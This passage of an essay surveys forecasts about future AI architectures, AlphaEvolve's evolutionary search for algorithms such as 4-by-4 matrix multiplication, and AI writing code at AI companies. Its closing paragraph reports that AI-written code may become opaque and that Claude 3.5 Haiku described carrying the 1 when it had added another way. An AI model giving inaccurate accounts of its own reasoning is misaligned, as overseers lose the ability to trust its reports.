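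Many current systems already look like hybrids, since they write and run ordinary programs. In addition to using its two official harnesses, ARC Prize tested Astra in one that let it execute code. There, Astra built tools for each game, such as planners and search algorithms. For a maze with guards, it wrote a maze solver, then added the rules of combat, and then added a model of the moving patrols. Marcus has cited the use of such tools as support for his position, with some justification. But if any model that can run a program counts as a hybrid, the forecast has already come true, and we can no longer learn much from it about future code.

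It is more informative to ask whether people will have to build the symbolic part. Astra wrote its own tools, and reached 99.9 per cent in a harness that gave it nowhere to run them. That counts against a strong version of the hybrid view. But the notes Astra kept in the games contained a compact algebra it had invented, so it may still have been working with symbols. Marcus's case would be much stronger if large networks kept failing on unfamiliar problems, however much training they had, until someone added a hand-written reasoning program.

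In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares leave the question open. They point out that people used to say language models could think only in a single pass and couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning, and that researchers then found a way around this. They think the field is good at overcoming obstacles, whether by improving language models or by replacing them. They discuss language models because these are what currently works, but they aren't sure that language models are the shortest path to superintelligence.

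This position is the easiest to defend because it rules out so little. It also fits the past few years better than the bolder forecasts do, since developers have repeatedly dealt with a limitation by changing part of the system and keeping the rest. One remaining limitation is that models learn very little after release. If developers fixed that with a modest addition to the transformer, neither pure scaling nor a complete replacement would have been necessary, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have been right not to choose between them.

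### When AI writes the code

All these forecasts concern programs that people design. AI systems have begun to take over some of that work. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better algorithms in a loop:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that gives any version a score.
2. A language model suggests changes to the program.
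3. The computer runs each new version and scores it.
4. The best versions go back to the language model as examples, and the loop repeats.

One of AlphaEvolve's results is a method for multiplying grids of numbers, which is most of what a language model does. The usual method for two 4-by-4 grids takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method for 2-by-2 grids that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice multiplies 4-by-4 grids in 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48, for grids that may contain complex numbers. AlphaEvolve also sped up one routine in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut their total training time by about 1 per cent.

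The new method consists only of multiplications, additions and subtractions in an unfamiliar order. Other algorithms that AI discovers will probably also be ordinary operations in an unfamiliar order, but perhaps no one will know why the steps are arranged as they are. In that case, a reader could not truthfully say "I could have written that" about the training program, just as they can't about the weights.

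This kind of search works best when a test is quick and automatic. A computer can quickly check whether a multiplication method is correct, but nobody has a quick test for the capacity to solve a wide range of new problems. Developers would have to train small models and compare them, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, this could lead them to discard an architecture whose advantage appears only at scale. Legg's theorem also suggests that developers of very general predictors would have to rely on experiments. AI can run more of those experiments, but the large ones will still take a lot of time and computing power.

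AI also writes much of the everyday code at AI companies. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May, compared with a few per cent at most before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure how many of the ideas came from Claude, because a programmer can decide exactly what a program should do and have Claude write the code. A second figure comes closer to measuring who does the research. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervise that work and Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

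So far, the evidence that AI has changed who writes the code is stronger than the evidence that it has changed the kind of algorithm the code contains. The style of the code could change before the algorithm does. Human programmers keep functions short and name things clearly so that colleagues can follow them, and microgpt is an extreme example. AI systems that write mainly for one another might drop these habits, and their programs could become long and hard to follow while still describing an ordinary transformer. Or they might find an algorithm as compact as the one Byrnes imagines. A person could ask the AI to explain its code but would have to test the explanation, because it could be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had carried the 1 when it had added the numbers in another way.
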